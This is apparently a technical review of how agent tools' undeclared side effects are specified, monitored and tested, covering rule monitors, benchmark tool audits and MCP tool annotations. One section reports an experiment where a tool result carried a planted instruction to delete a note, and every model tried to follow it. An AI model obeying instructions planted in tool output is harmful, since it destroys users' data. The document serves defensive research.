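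In the file store, the update function for `clean_archive()` would remove the temporary files from the table and keep the report's copy. Even if the function's author knew that the tool also deletes old copies, she couldn't do much better, because the result "Removed 1 temporary file" doesn't specify which ones it deleted. She would have to work that out from dates in the table.

When a result fails its postcondition, the program leaves the table unchanged, although the tool has already run. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a weather service leaves out the humidity, so the program discards the answer and calls another service. This is harmless because a weather lookup changes nothing. With two tools that send invoices, the same procedure could send a customer two invoices, and the table would list only the one whose result passed. ContrAgent can also withhold a result from an agent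 after the tool has run, and Xiao and colleagues warn that this "does not undo effects of the tool execution".

An outdated table can even lead the program to reject correct information. Liu and colleagues give a simplified contract for the `ListFiles` tool, under which the program accepts a listing only if it matches the file system in the table. If the agent used this tool on the archive after the clean-up, the table would contain copies of both `report.txt` and `notes.txt`, but the real listing would show only `notes.txt`. The program would discard the listing, keep the wrong table, and exclude `ListFiles` for the rest of the run.

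Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that every run is safe if all the contracts are sound and the initial table satisfies the chosen invariants. In their definition, a contract is sound if each accepted result leads to a table that is well-typed and consistent, for example with no duplicate names. Their formulas treat a tool's result as a function of the table and don't include the real state. A table can be well-typed even if it includes a copy of the report that no longer exists. The theorem would apply to the real store only if every update function also matched everything its tool does to the values in the table, and nothing else changed them.

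The checks improve task performance. On three groups of tasks that use MCP servers, GPT-5.2 had a mean success rate of 57.0% with the full system and 37.6% without either kind of check. The largest group of postcondition failures, 6.3% of all attempted calls, consisted of empty results that often came with a success code. In these cases the tool did less than expected, which a check on the result is well suited to detect. The experiments are less informative about tools that do more than expected, and Liu and colleagues note that their test environment is largely static.

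### Reading the state just before a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, let rules refer to the tools' real state. Their system, Agent-C, has its own language for rules about the order of calls. The backup rule would be:

```
Before(delete(file = f1), True, backup(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

Before any call that deletes f1, the agent must have backed up a file f2 with the same name. The 5 May trace satisfies this rule too. But a tool's developer can also supply projection functions, which read part of the tool's state without changing it. With a projection function `in_archive`, the author can write:

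```
Before(delete(file = f1), True, backup(file = f2),
       f1 == f2 && state(in_archive(f1)) == true)
```

When the model proposes `delete(report.txt)`, Agent-C runs `in_archive(report.txt)`, which returns false. It adds the proposed call and this reading to the trace, then uses an automated solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rule. None can, so Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. The readings stay in the trace, so an auditor can later see that the copy was missing at that point.

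One of the paper's rules for a retail agent requires that the agent has looked up the customer by email and that the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C reads the order's owner afresh but takes the customer's identity from the earlier lookup, so that part of the check depends on that result still being true. If another tool has since moved the email address to a different account, the old lookup still satisfies the requirement.

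Agent-C's language can't express a general frame condition either. A `Before` rule can compare the current reading with the arguments and output of an earlier call, but not with an earlier reading. An author therefore can't directly require that `in_archive(notes.txt)` be the same after `clean_archive()` as before it.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace with that call added still satisfies them. For the rules to hold in the real store too, a projection function has to read the state that the rule is about. Suppose `backup(f)` saves a copy and adds a row to an index, and `clean_archive()` deletes the copy but leaves the row. If `in_archive` reads the index, it still returns "true", and the agent may delete the last copy of `f`. The state also has to stay the same between the reading and the call, and Kamath and colleagues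 assume that no other process modifies it.

In experiments on two customer-service benchmarks, every run with Agent-C followed the rules. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 93% of ordinary retail tasks and 70% of ordinary airline tasks. Rule-following was measured by analysing the trace after each run, and harm by whether the agent had made calls from a list of malicious ones. Both measures depend on which calls the agent made, so a perfect score is what the theorem predicts and isn't separate evidence about what the tools changed.

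### Reading the store or completing the list

An author who has learned what `clean_archive()` does could repair her monitor by reading the archive before each deletion, as Agent-C can, or by adding the missing effect to her rules. To do the latter, she can keep the original formula and add:

G(clean_archive() → (¬delete(f) W backup(f)))

W is "weak until", so after a clean-up the agent may not delete f unless it first makes a new backup. This blocks the deletion of the report on 5 May, but it also blocks the deletion of `notes.txt`, whose 7-day-old copy survived the clean-up. A precise rule needs the age of each copy. ContrAgent's software has a predicate for the time since an event, and a rule using it would work until somebody changed the 30-day limit in the tool's settings.

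Reading the archive avoids these complications, since it doesn't matter who removed the copy or why. But it protects only against deletions that come after the copy is lost. Suppose the agent backed up `plan.txt` in March and deleted the live file in April, when the copy was still there. The monitor reads the archive before that deletion, finds the copy, and correctly allows the deletion. On 5 May, `clean_archive()` removes the only remaining copy. To prevent this, the monitor has to block the clean-up, and it needs the effect list to do so because the present state doesn't show what a call is about to do.

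| What happens | Reading the archive before each deletion | Completing the effect list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `clean_archive()` removes the report's copy, then the agent tries to delete the report | Caught | Caught |
| A colleague empties the archive by hand, then the agent tries to delete the report | Caught | Missed |
| A colleague empties the archive between the check and the deletion | Missed | Missed |
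| A new version of `backup(f)` keeps only the ten latest copies | Caught at the next deletion | Missed until someone updates the list |
| `clean_archive()` removes the only copy of `plan.txt` | Missed | Caught if a rule also covers clean-ups |
| `clean_archive()` makes the remaining copies readable by the whole company | Missed | Caught only if the list and a rule cover permissions |

A completed list can also be wrong, whether the author writes it from the code or a program infers it from test runs. Reading the store can reveal such errors. If the monitor predicts the archive's contents from the list and then reads the archive, a mismatch means that the list lacks an effect, that something other than the agent's tools changed the archive, or that the reading is faulty. In the `ListFiles` example, the program encounters this mismatch and discards the listing. It would do better to stop and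 have someone find out why the listing differs from the prediction.

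## Tests of tools against written contracts

A developer can check a tool for undeclared effects without waiting for an agent's run to reveal them. She runs the tool in a disposable copy of its environment, saves the state before and after, and compares the change with a contract. In September 2026 Rohith Reddy Bellibatlu, Zichong Wang and Wenbin Zhang did this for 34 agent-benchmark tools that are supposed to change state. The `refuel_data` contract comes from their audit, *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*

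The tools come from four benchmarks. tau2-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. AgentDojo tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's health records, and MM-ToolSandbox sets tasks that involve images as well as text. Each benchmark grades an agent by the results its calls returned or the state they left, so its scores depend on the tools working as described.

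### How a sentence becomes a test

Besides preconditions, effects and frame clauses, the auditors' contracts can list the arguments that should make a difference and the properties that should always be true. When a clause quotes its source, a program checks that the quoted words appear at the cited line.

`refuel_data` adds mobile data to a customer's phone line, and its description includes the condition "Line status must be Active". The audit tests this condition in five steps:

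1. The contract's author turns the sentence into a formula: in the state before the call, the line named in the call has the status Active.
2. She adds that if the formula is false, the tool must raise an error and leave the state unchanged.
3. The checker searches the benchmark's own data for a call that makes the formula false, and finds a customer with a suspended line.
4. It builds a fresh environment, takes a snapshot of the state, and asks for 40 GB on that line.
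5. It takes a second snapshot and compares the two.

The tool reported success, added the 40 GB and billed the customer $80. A programmer had commented out the code that checks the line's status.

The checker gives each clause one of three verdicts. "Violates" means the formula was false, as here, and "conforms" means it was true. "Untestable" means the checker couldn't evaluate the formula, and in the main audit the recorded reason was always that no test call, or probe, had reached the relevant state. A tool conforms if the checker evaluated at least one of its clauses and found no violations, so it can conform even if the checker never evaluated its frame clauses.

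### Tools that do less than they promise

The auditors confirmed eight findings. Seven concern tools:

| Benchmark | Tool | Expected behaviour | Actual behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedAgentBench | writing to a health record | updates the record | changes nothing and reports success |
| tau2-bench | `refuel_data` | refuses inactive lines | adds data and bills the customer |
| tau2-bench | `cancel_reservation` | releases the seats | leaves them taken |
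| AgentDojo | `update_scheduled_transaction` | can switch a recurring payment on or off | can only switch it on |
| AgentDojo | `reserve_car_rental` | stores the end time | drops it, but repeats it in the reply |
| AgentDojo | `invite_user_to_slack` | sends an invitation by email | never uses the email address |
| MM-ToolSandbox | `venmo_social` | sorts a listing as requested | ignores the requested order |

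The eighth finding is that MedAgentBench's graders don't read the record after a write in any of the 150 tasks that involve one. They look for the message "executed successfully" in the transcript instead. The agent receives this message even though writes don't reach the simulated records, a design choice documented in the benchmark's paper. The published success rates on these tasks, which go up to 71.33%, therefore measure whether a model sent a suitable request.

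To see whether the `refuel_data` fault could affect scores, the auditors took the 1,120 phone-company tasks whose reference solution calls the tool. In each solution, they added a call that suspends the line before the refuel and another that resumes it afterwards. The benchmark's evaluator gave full marks to all 1,120 modified solutions with the faulty tool and failed all of them with a repaired one. None of the original reference solutions refuels an inactive line, so the experiment doesn't show how often the fault affects a real score.

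The auditors then tested all 25 AgentDojo tools that change state. At least five differ from their descriptions, 17 conform, and three could not be tested because the checker crashed. One of the five is `cancel_calendar_event`. According to its description, a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar, but the code only changes the event's status, and the listing tools still return it. This was the only fault that the checker's test runs found in code nobody had already suspected.

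### The frame clauses

When a tool should refuse a call, the frame condition is easy to write because the two snapshots must be identical. When the call should succeed, the author has to separate the intended change from everything else, which the audit's frame clauses do poorly.

Suppose an agent calls `cancel_reservation` for reservation r. An author would like to write:

for every k ≠ r, post.reservations[k] = pre.reservations[k]

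The audit's language for frame clauses can name a whole collection but can't exclude a single key from it. The clause "No reservation changed" would be false after every successful cancellation, so the auditors used a weaker clause about an unrelated collection. A faulty tool that cancelled all of the customer's reservations would still satisfy that clause.

The checker also evaluates frame clauses only on calls that meet all the preconditions and raise no error. The auditors justify this by saying that a call that raises an error leaves the state unchanged. That's true of a tool that checks everything before it writes anything, but not of one that updates one table and then fails on a second. The checker would catch such a partial write if the call broke a precondition, because the whole state must stay the same in that case. If the call met every precondition and failed for another reason,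 such as a full disk, no clause would cover the write.

In the first version of the checker, 35 frame clauses never ran, and nothing in the output showed this. This is easy to miss because a clause that never runs produces no violations, just like one that passes. The auditors found the problem in a later sweep and fixed it before they produced any of the published numbers.

Under the audit's rules, a mismatch can be a headline finding only if the violated clause comes from text that the agent can see, such as the tool's description. The two frame clauses for `refuel_data` aren't based on any such text. If the tool had also wiped another customer's data, the checker could have recorded a violation, but the auditors couldn't have made it a headline finding. The rule is reasonable for judging whether a tool behaves as documented, but it works badly for undeclared effects because few descriptions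 specify what a tool leaves unchanged.

### Why no finding is an excess change

Each of the seven tools changes only locations that its description gives reason to expect. `refuel_data` comes closest to an exception because it changes the state when it should refuse, but it changes only the data allowance and the bill, as a permitted refuel does.

One explanation is that the tools really make few excess changes. Programmers write benchmark tools as simplified stand-ins for real services, and it's easier to leave a step out of a stand-in than to add an unwanted one. The auditors cite a complaint that such tools are often stubs without downstream side effects. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a similar limit in its own test environment, where an unintended write affects a single record. In a system with cascading business rules, the same write could trigger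 further changes that the paper's tasks cannot produce.

The other explanation is that the audit wasn't looking for excess changes. It sorts faults into six classes:

- **Phantom effect:** the tool reports success but the promised change is missing.
- **Unenforced precondition:** the tool acts when it should refuse.
- **Ignored argument:** an argument that should matter makes no difference to the state.
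- **Partial effect:** some promised changes happen and others don't.
- **Invariant break:** a sequence of permitted calls makes a general rule about the state false.
- **Reset leak:** resetting the environment doesn't restore its original state.

A frame violation counts as a partial effect if the same call also omits a promised change. If the tool makes every promised change plus an extra one, no class fits unless the extra change breaks a general rule. The auditors settled on these classes after finding the faults in tau2-bench and MedAgentBench, all of which involved something missing.

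The way they found the faults supports the same conclusion. They found seven of the eight by reading code, and the eighth with a scanner that searches code for five signs of omission, such as a commented-out check or an argument that appears only in a log message. None of the five patterns matches an extra write. A person reading the code could still have noticed one, so the audit is some evidence that obvious excess changes are rare in these 34 tools. It is almost no evidence about tools connected to real databases, where triggers and cascades can make changes that don't appear in the tool's code.

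### Planted faults

To measure how much the checker misses, the auditors planted faults in tools, a method called mutation testing. These are the results for the benchmark tools:

| Type of planted fault | Planted | Detected | Missed | Untestable or error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom effect | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Unenforced precondition | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Ignored argument | 21 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
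| Partial effect | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Invariant break | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The checker detected 11 of the 51 faults and missed 33. In 29 of the misses, the contract had a clause that covered the fault, but no probe made the faulty tool behave differently from the original. Some of these faults may have been harmless. The contract lacked a relevant clause in only two cases. On tau2-bench, 96 of the 180 clause results were untestable for a similar reason. Better probes would therefore have helped much more than better contracts.

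The planted faults belong to the audit's own six classes, so none of them is simply an extra write, and the detection rate for undeclared effects is unknown. The auditors also planted faults without regard to the classes in a small set of invented tools. Of the 229 that changed a tool's behaviour, the checker missed 225. For 119 of the missed faults, the contract had no relevant clause, and for another 86, the probes never reached the state that would have revealed the fault.

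All 25 of the checker's flags on planted faults were correct, across both the benchmark tools and the invented ones. The auditors put the lower end of the 95% interval for this rate at 86.7%. They also tried five harmless cases designed to look like faults, and the checker wrongly flagged two. In one of the two, a probe set a reservation's baggage to the number of bags it already had. The state stayed the same, so the checker reported that the tool ignored the argument.

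The contract writer could also misread the description. The auditors had two separate sessions of the same family of language models write contracts for several tools and ran both sets on the same probes. The two sets gave the same verdict in 98 of 99 comparisons. This is good evidence that a model turns a sentence into the same formula twice, but it doesn't show that two people would agree, since models from one family may share a misreading. It is also weak evidence about frame clauses that aren't based on a sentence in the description, because the contract writer first has to decide what to protect.

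### Sampling inputs and locations

A frame test can miss an undeclared change because no probe triggers it or because no clause covers the location. Suppose the change happens in a fraction p of calls, and a frame clause covers it with probability q. If the tester makes n independent calls, the chance of detecting it is:

q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

If each call has probability p = 0.02 of triggering the change, and a clause covers the place where it occurs with probability q = 0.5, a tester has a 1% chance of detecting the change with one call and about 9% with ten. After 149 calls, the tester is 95% likely to have triggered the change at least once but only about 48% likely to have detected it. More calls cannot raise the chance of detection above 50%, because half of such changes occur in places that no clause covers.

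At the 95% confidence level, the formula shows that a single clean call rules out only changes that happen in more than 95% of such calls, even if the clauses cover every location. After 149 clean calls, changes that happen in more than 2% of such calls can be ruled out.

All of this assumes that the tester draws calls at random from the ones agents will make. The audit's checker instead takes its values from each benchmark's data. If that data never triggers a change, p is zero and no number of probes will reveal the change. For example, an archive that holds only recent copies never triggers the deletion of old ones.

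### Comparing the whole state

*Agent-Diff* grades agents against a list of permitted changes and fails an agent that makes any other change, except to fields the evaluators have chosen to ignore, such as the time of the last update. A tester can avoid the limits of frame clauses by testing single calls the same way. For `cancel_reservation`, she would list the cancelled reservation's status and the released seats, and a change to any other reservation would fail the test without a clause of its own.

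The comparison still covers only what the snapshots contain. Agent-Diff's snapshots cover tables for things like messages, files and calendar events, but leave out notifications, analytics and caching, which its designers consider irrelevant to grading. Notifications would be relevant to a tester who wanted to know whether cancelling a meeting emails everyone invited.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whole-state comparison. It studies agents that modify the software they run on, for example by changing a setting or adding a tool. Each modification comes with a declared list of effects. The system identifies the actual effects by comparing snapshots and recording effects while the modification runs, and it rejects the modification if any are missing from the list. Sah and colleagues removed at least one true effect from the lists of 300 modifications,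 and the system caught all 300. It raised no false alarms on 300 matching modifications with complete lists.

The audit's checker, by contrast, caught 11 of 51 planted faults. One probably important difference between the tasks is that the audit's checker first had to make the fault happen, whereas in Sah and colleagues' test the modification had already caused each omitted effect, so the system only had to notice it. Sah and colleagues also chose every omitted effect from the parts of the state that their system models, and they exclude outside processes and network state from their claims.

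Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, address that last problem by limiting where changes can happen. Their software for running coding agents fingerprints every file in the agent's workspace before and after each call. Commands run in a sandbox that confines them to the workspace and blocks the network, so any lasting change should be in the files that the software compares. This suits a tool that edits code, but blocking the network would prevent an email tool from producing the effect a tester wants to observe.

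Even a complete pair of snapshots doesn't reveal a change that the tool undoes before the second snapshot is taken. If `clean_archive()` made every copy public while it worked and private again at the end, the snapshots would be identical, although someone might have downloaded a copy in between. Snapshots also don't show the part of the footprint that a tool only read.

### Contracts learned from runs

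Writing contracts by hand is slow, so some researchers have tried to generate them. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses a language model to write a contract from a tool's name, description, input and output schema, documentation and recorded runs. The contract lists what the tool requires, what it produces, a risk level and optionally a cost. The contract is meant to help a filter show an agent only the tool it needs next, instead of hundreds.

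They tested this on 100 invented tools whose correct contracts they knew. They scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed, and is 1 for a perfect list. Averaged over several models, contracts written from the documentation and schema scored 1.00 for preconditions but only 0.77 for effects. With both documentation and recorded runs, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts matched the correct ones exactly.

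The recorded runs helped because they include the state before and after each call. Several models concluded from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events. The next tool needed the identifier of a particular event, and the recorded runs showed that the search produces one. When Opus 4.8 wrote contracts from the documentation alone, the filter showed the correct next tool at 84.1% of 283 steps. When the model also had the recorded runs, the filter showed the correct tool at every step. Agents using the learned contracts completed 98.0% of 102 tasks, compared with 99.0% with the correct contracts and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools.

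Contract2Tool can learn an effect that the documentation omits if the effect appears in the runs. However, its contracts don't include frame conditions, and they list what a tool produces, with no separate list of what it removes. The runs were simulated and mostly successful, so they contain only the effects built into the benchmark. Babu and Iyer acknowledge that a real tool may have effects that never appear in the available runs.

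The language model could still guess such an effect. Given only a tool's name, the models scored 0.86 for effects, so they must have relied partly on what tools with similar names usually do. A model might guess that `clean_archive` deletes old copies. But Contract2Tool accepts only effects from a fixed vocabulary, and without a run that shows the deletion, the guess would be no better supported than a wrong one. A tester could use the guess to choose a probe, such as a run with a 40-day-old copy in the archive.

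Research on planning gives a more exact account of what runs can establish. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider a learner that sees the full state before and after each action. Any value that changed must be an effect, and a value can be an effect only if it is present after every run. Suppose the learner has seen `clean_archive()` run once, on an archive with a temporary file and recent copies of the report and the notes:

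| Location | Before | After | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| temporary file | present | absent | "absent" is an effect |
| copy of the report | present | present | "absent" is not an effect |
| copy of the notes | present | present | "absent" is not an effect |

By this reasoning, a single run proves that the tool never deletes the report's copy. The proof is valid only if an action has the same effects in every state, as Stern and Juba's model assumes. `clean_archive()` breaks this assumption because it deletes only old copies.

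In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) prove that learning effects that depend on a condition may take exponentially many runs. For example, a state with 20 yes-or-no properties has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations, and a tool might have an extra effect in only one of them. Setting a small limit in advance on how many properties a condition can involve makes the learning manageable.

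Stern and Juba's algorithm avoids calling a tool in states where the call might have effects it hasn't seen, though it doesn't predict those effects. If the algorithm has seen `clean_archive()` run only on archives without old copies, it treats "no copy is old" as a precondition, and its plans won't call the tool on 5 May. This protects the report even if no one has observed the deletion, but only if the recorded state includes the age of each copy. The algorithm also rules out many harmless calls at first. In Stern and Juba's example of a delivery truck, it initially allows the truck to drive from A to B only if a certain package is in the right place, and drops that condition after seeing another run.

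Inferring a contract from code leads to the opposite error, listing changes that may never happen. *AutoFrame* (2018) describes a program that reads a procedure's code and generates its modifies clause. The program ignores branch conditions, so if one branch changes `a` and another changes `c`, it lists both, even if the first branch can never run. For `clean_archive()`, this approach would list the old copies immediately, whatever their age at the time.

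## What tool interfaces can declare, and what servers do declare

Inferring a modifies clause requires the tool's code, and learning a contract from runs requires a record of those runs. An application that connects to somebody else's server usually has neither. It has the tool's definition, where only the free-text description and the annotations are meant to describe the tool's behaviour.

### Four hints as frame conditions

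The Model Context Protocol has had tool annotations since March 2025. Besides a display title, a server can set four of them, each true or false. The protocol's maintainers explained their meanings and defaults in a March 2026 post. The last column below restates each one as a frame condition, which is an interpretation and not the maintainers' wording.

| Annotation | Default | Meaning when true | What it promises will stay unchanged |
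| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool doesn't modify its environment | If true, everything |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may make destructive changes | If false, everything that already exists |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | If true, everything, but only during the repeat |
| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool deals with external entities | If false, everything outside the tool's own domain |

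In the notation of the file store, a read-only tool satisfies s′(l) = s(l) for every location l. A non-destructive tool satisfies it for every l that was not "absent" before the call, so the tool may fill empty locations but not alter or empty full ones. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# programmers calls these "only additive updates". An idempotent tool satisfies c(c(s)) = c(s), where c(s) is the state after a call c in state s, so the first call may change anything but repeating it changes nothing more. The restatement of `openWorldHint` is the loosest of the four, because that hint also concerns where a tool's output comes from.

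Each annotation defaults to the value that gives no guarantee, so a tool without annotations may change anything, like a JML method without a modifies clause. This is safe for an application that respects the defaults, because a server author who forgets the annotations makes no false promise.

None of the four hints comes with definitions of its terms. An email tool's developer may not consider the read flag part of the "environment". The maintainers acknowledge a similar problem with `openWorldHint`, where "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. "Destructive" is also unclear. Sending an email is additive on a strict reading, since it adds a message to a mailbox and removes nothing, but researchers who classify tools by their consequences usually count it as destructive because it can't be unsent.

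The hints also can't be used to specify a resource. A modifies clause in Dafny can refer to the method's arguments, but each hint is a single true-or-false value for the whole tool, set before anyone has chosen any arguments. The author of `set_phone(customer, number)` can declare that the tool overwrites data, but not that it overwrites only the phone number of the customer in the call. *Phantom.Tool.Annotation*, part of the documentation for the Phantom MCP server library, notes that `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only for tools that aren't read-only, so only ten of the 16 ways to set the four hints differ in meaning.

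The file store example shows how little the ten combinations of hint values can express. `clean_archive()` is not read-only, is destructive, and has a closed domain, since it touches only the store. It is idempotent if repeated immediately, though a call on 29 May would also delete the copy of `notes.txt`. Someone who had read only the description would choose the same values as someone who had read the code, because removing temporary files is also destructive. The hints therefore rule out none of the eight final states that the description allows, including state B, in which the report's copy is gone.

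`delete(f)` gets the same four values. So does `backup(f)`, if each new copy replaces the previous one and the copy's date doesn't count as part of the state. An application that saw only the annotations couldn't tell the two tools apart.

A server author can put a footprint elsewhere in the definition, either in the description or in a free-form field called `_meta`, for example as a list of path patterns under a key of her own. The maintainers recommend `_meta` for experiments and for organisations that run both the server and the application, but an off-the-shelf application won't read a key it has no code for. The same limit applies to information about pairs of calls. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) list what a program would need to know to retry, undo or reorder calls safely, such as whether two calls on the same resource give the same result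 in either order. They conclude that the annotations can't fully express any item on the list, and that anything an author adds by other means has to be learned tool by tool.

### What the maintainers expect of hints

The maintainers have doubted the value of annotations from the start. When they reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The group compromised by calling every annotation a hint. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications must treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

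According to the March 2026 post, hints can help an application decide when to ask for confirmation, and can help users understand a tool before running it. A company that runs its own servers can base rules on them, and a program that enforces rules can use them along with other evidence. The maintainers also list what hints can't do:

- They don't make a model resist malicious instructions in the data it reads.
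- They don't stop a server from deleting files while declaring itself read-only.
- They don't guarantee anything, which is a job for sandboxes and network controls.
- They don't describe the risk of a session, since that depends on which other tools the agent has.

The post ends with questions for judging new annotations, and a footprint field would satisfy some of them but not others. It would change what an application does, by letting it ask for confirmation only when a call may touch files the user cares about. It would also help with combinations of tools, because an application could notice that `clean_archive()` and `backup(f)` write to the same place. But the maintainers distinguish hints, which remain useful if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which have to be true. They want contracts enforced outside the annotations, in the authorisation layer or the software that runs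 the tools. A frame condition is mostly useless if it's false, so by this test it is a contract, though a false footprint could still be useful as something to check against.

In March 2026 there were five open proposals for new annotations or related features. Going by their titles, most concern whether data is trustworthy, secret or sensitive, and none is about which state a tool changes. The Model Context Protocol project has since set up an interest group, which can only make recommendations and has six proposals on its agenda. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether a tool's response should carry annotations too. Both matter for frame conditions. A fixed annotation for `clean_archive()` has to allow for the worst case, in which the call deletes old copies. An annotation computed just before the call could reflect whether the archive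 has any old copies, and one attached to the response could report what the call removed.

Neither idea is in the specification. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) compares the July 2026 edition with the previous one, from November 2025, and none of the listed changes concerns tool annotations. One change, however, makes part of a call's footprint easier to see. The protocol no longer has sessions, which let a server store information about a connection between calls. A server that needs to keep something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the application an identifier for it, and the agent passes that identifier as an ordinary argument. Anyone with the full trace can see which calls used the same basket, but not what they did to it.

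### How many tools have annotations

Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints that servers send. On 27 July 2026 they copied the protocol's official registry, which listed 18,688 different servers. They left out about half of these, which had no remote address, because testing them would have meant installing and running somebody else's program. They asked each of the other 9,234 servers for its list of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest couldn't be reached. Of the 98,291 tools returned, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints and 61.7% had all four.

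Most of the tools with hints come from one publisher, Pipeworx. It runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 44,227 of the tools (45%), every one of which has all four hints. Among tools from other publishers, 52.8% have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four. The most common combination in the census (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% of those from other publishers. It probably comes from a template, and a value copied from a template is weak evidence that anyone considered what the particular tool does.

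In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew a random sample of 400 servers from the registry as it stood on 22 August. The sample came from 7,258 servers that users install through npm, a repository of JavaScript packages, and run on their own computers. He started each server once, without repairing anything or supplying passwords. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a study of security flaws, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular GitHub projects. Only 325 of them used the annotations field.

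| Sample | Servers | Tools | Tools without annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 4,838 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without Pipeworx | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar, local servers drawn at random | 195 | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, popular GitHub projects | 100 | 1,856 | 82.5% |

Removing one publisher closes about two-thirds of the gap between the first and third rows. Much of the rest could be due to chance. Each server in Afsar's sample annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers), so the sample is closer to 194 independent observations than to 2,766. In that sample, 63% of servers had no annotations, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. One server supplied 300 tools, enough to move the tool-level figure by nearly 11 points. There may also be a real difference between remote and local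 servers, since companies run many of the remote ones as products.

Popularity doesn't explain the differences in any simple way. Afsar had earlier run the same program on 24 well-known servers and found that 41.5% of their tools lacked annotations, a smaller share than in his random draw. He concluded that hand-picked samples make annotations look more common than they are. But the popular projects that Shi and colleagues chose had the fewest annotations of all. Their method also differed in other ways, such as excluding projects that generate tool definitions as they run. A reasonable summary is that around half of independently published tools have no annotations, and that the proportion varies a lot depending on who chooses the sample.

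The census is more informative when we read the hints as frame conditions. Servers declare at least 52.8% of all tools read-only, a promise that calls to them change nothing. They mark about another 9.8% non-destructive but not read-only, a promise that existing data stays as it is. They declare only 3.1% destructive. Excluding Pipeworx, these figures are roughly 26%, 8.5% and 3.2%. So servers most often make the strongest promise available, which would also take the most work to verify.

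Trofimov and Novikov called no tools, and Afsar called none that could have side effects. Their figures therefore cover only what servers declare. Checking that a tool marked read-only changes nothing requires comparing the declaration with the code or running the tool.

### Whether applications use the hints

An annotation protects a user only if some program acts on it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined both sides by reading source code. For the servers, they sampled 1,000 repositories from the official registry: the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Language models labelled the tools. Two people checked 60 of the labels and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation in 58 cases.

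An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. About 70% have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive annotation, and another 20% have only the annotation. The split between these two groups is uncertain (the 95% interval for the 70% is 43% to 88%), but the total is more certain, at 82% to 95%. Most of the remaining tools ask for a confirmation that the model can supply itself, for example by setting an argument called `confirm` to true.

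For the other side, Yao and colleagues traced what happens by default to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source applications and developer kits:

| Default behaviour | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Asks the user before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Uses the annotations to decide whether to ask | 1 |
| Has a language model decide | 1 |
| Has no approval step | 32 |

Codex CLI, a coding agent, is the one that decides from annotations. VS Code, one of the seven that ask, doesn't ask about tools marked read-only. In 39 of the 41 programs, marking a tool destructive made no difference because the program either asked anyway or never asked.

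They also ran a small server with a tool for deleting notes, correctly marked as destructive, and had agents delete a note. One coding agent and four developer kits deleted it without asking anyone. In a second experiment, a tool that listed the notes added an instruction to delete a different note. With the annotation as the only safeguard, five inexpensive models tried to follow the planted instruction 180 times across the four kits, and all 180 deletions went through.

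They then paired each of 269 destructive tools with each host program. Among the 25 applications (leaving out the developer kits), 60.7% of pairs required no human approval for the call. If every application asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, as the protocol's defaults would suggest, the figure would drop to 5.4%. The declarations that servers already send would therefore be enough to eliminate most of the pairs that need no approval. But applications would also interrupt users more often, asking for approval on 82.6% of the suspicious-looking but harmless calls, up from 32.5%.

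These pairs aren't weighted by how many people use each program, and users can change the defaults. Closed-source products seem to require approval more often. When Yao and colleagues added seven of them, based on their documentation, the share of unapproved pairs fell to 47.5%. The 5.4% is also too low as an estimate for destructive tools in general, because the program that picked out likely candidates missed many of these tools.

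Even the applications that ask for approval would give a user little protection against an undeclared effect. A user who sees a request to run `clean_archive()` will assume it deletes temporary files and approve it. According to the maintainers' post, no application showed annotations in its approval prompts. Showing them would add only that the call may be destructive, and the user already expects it to remove something.

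### A world in which tools declare their footprints

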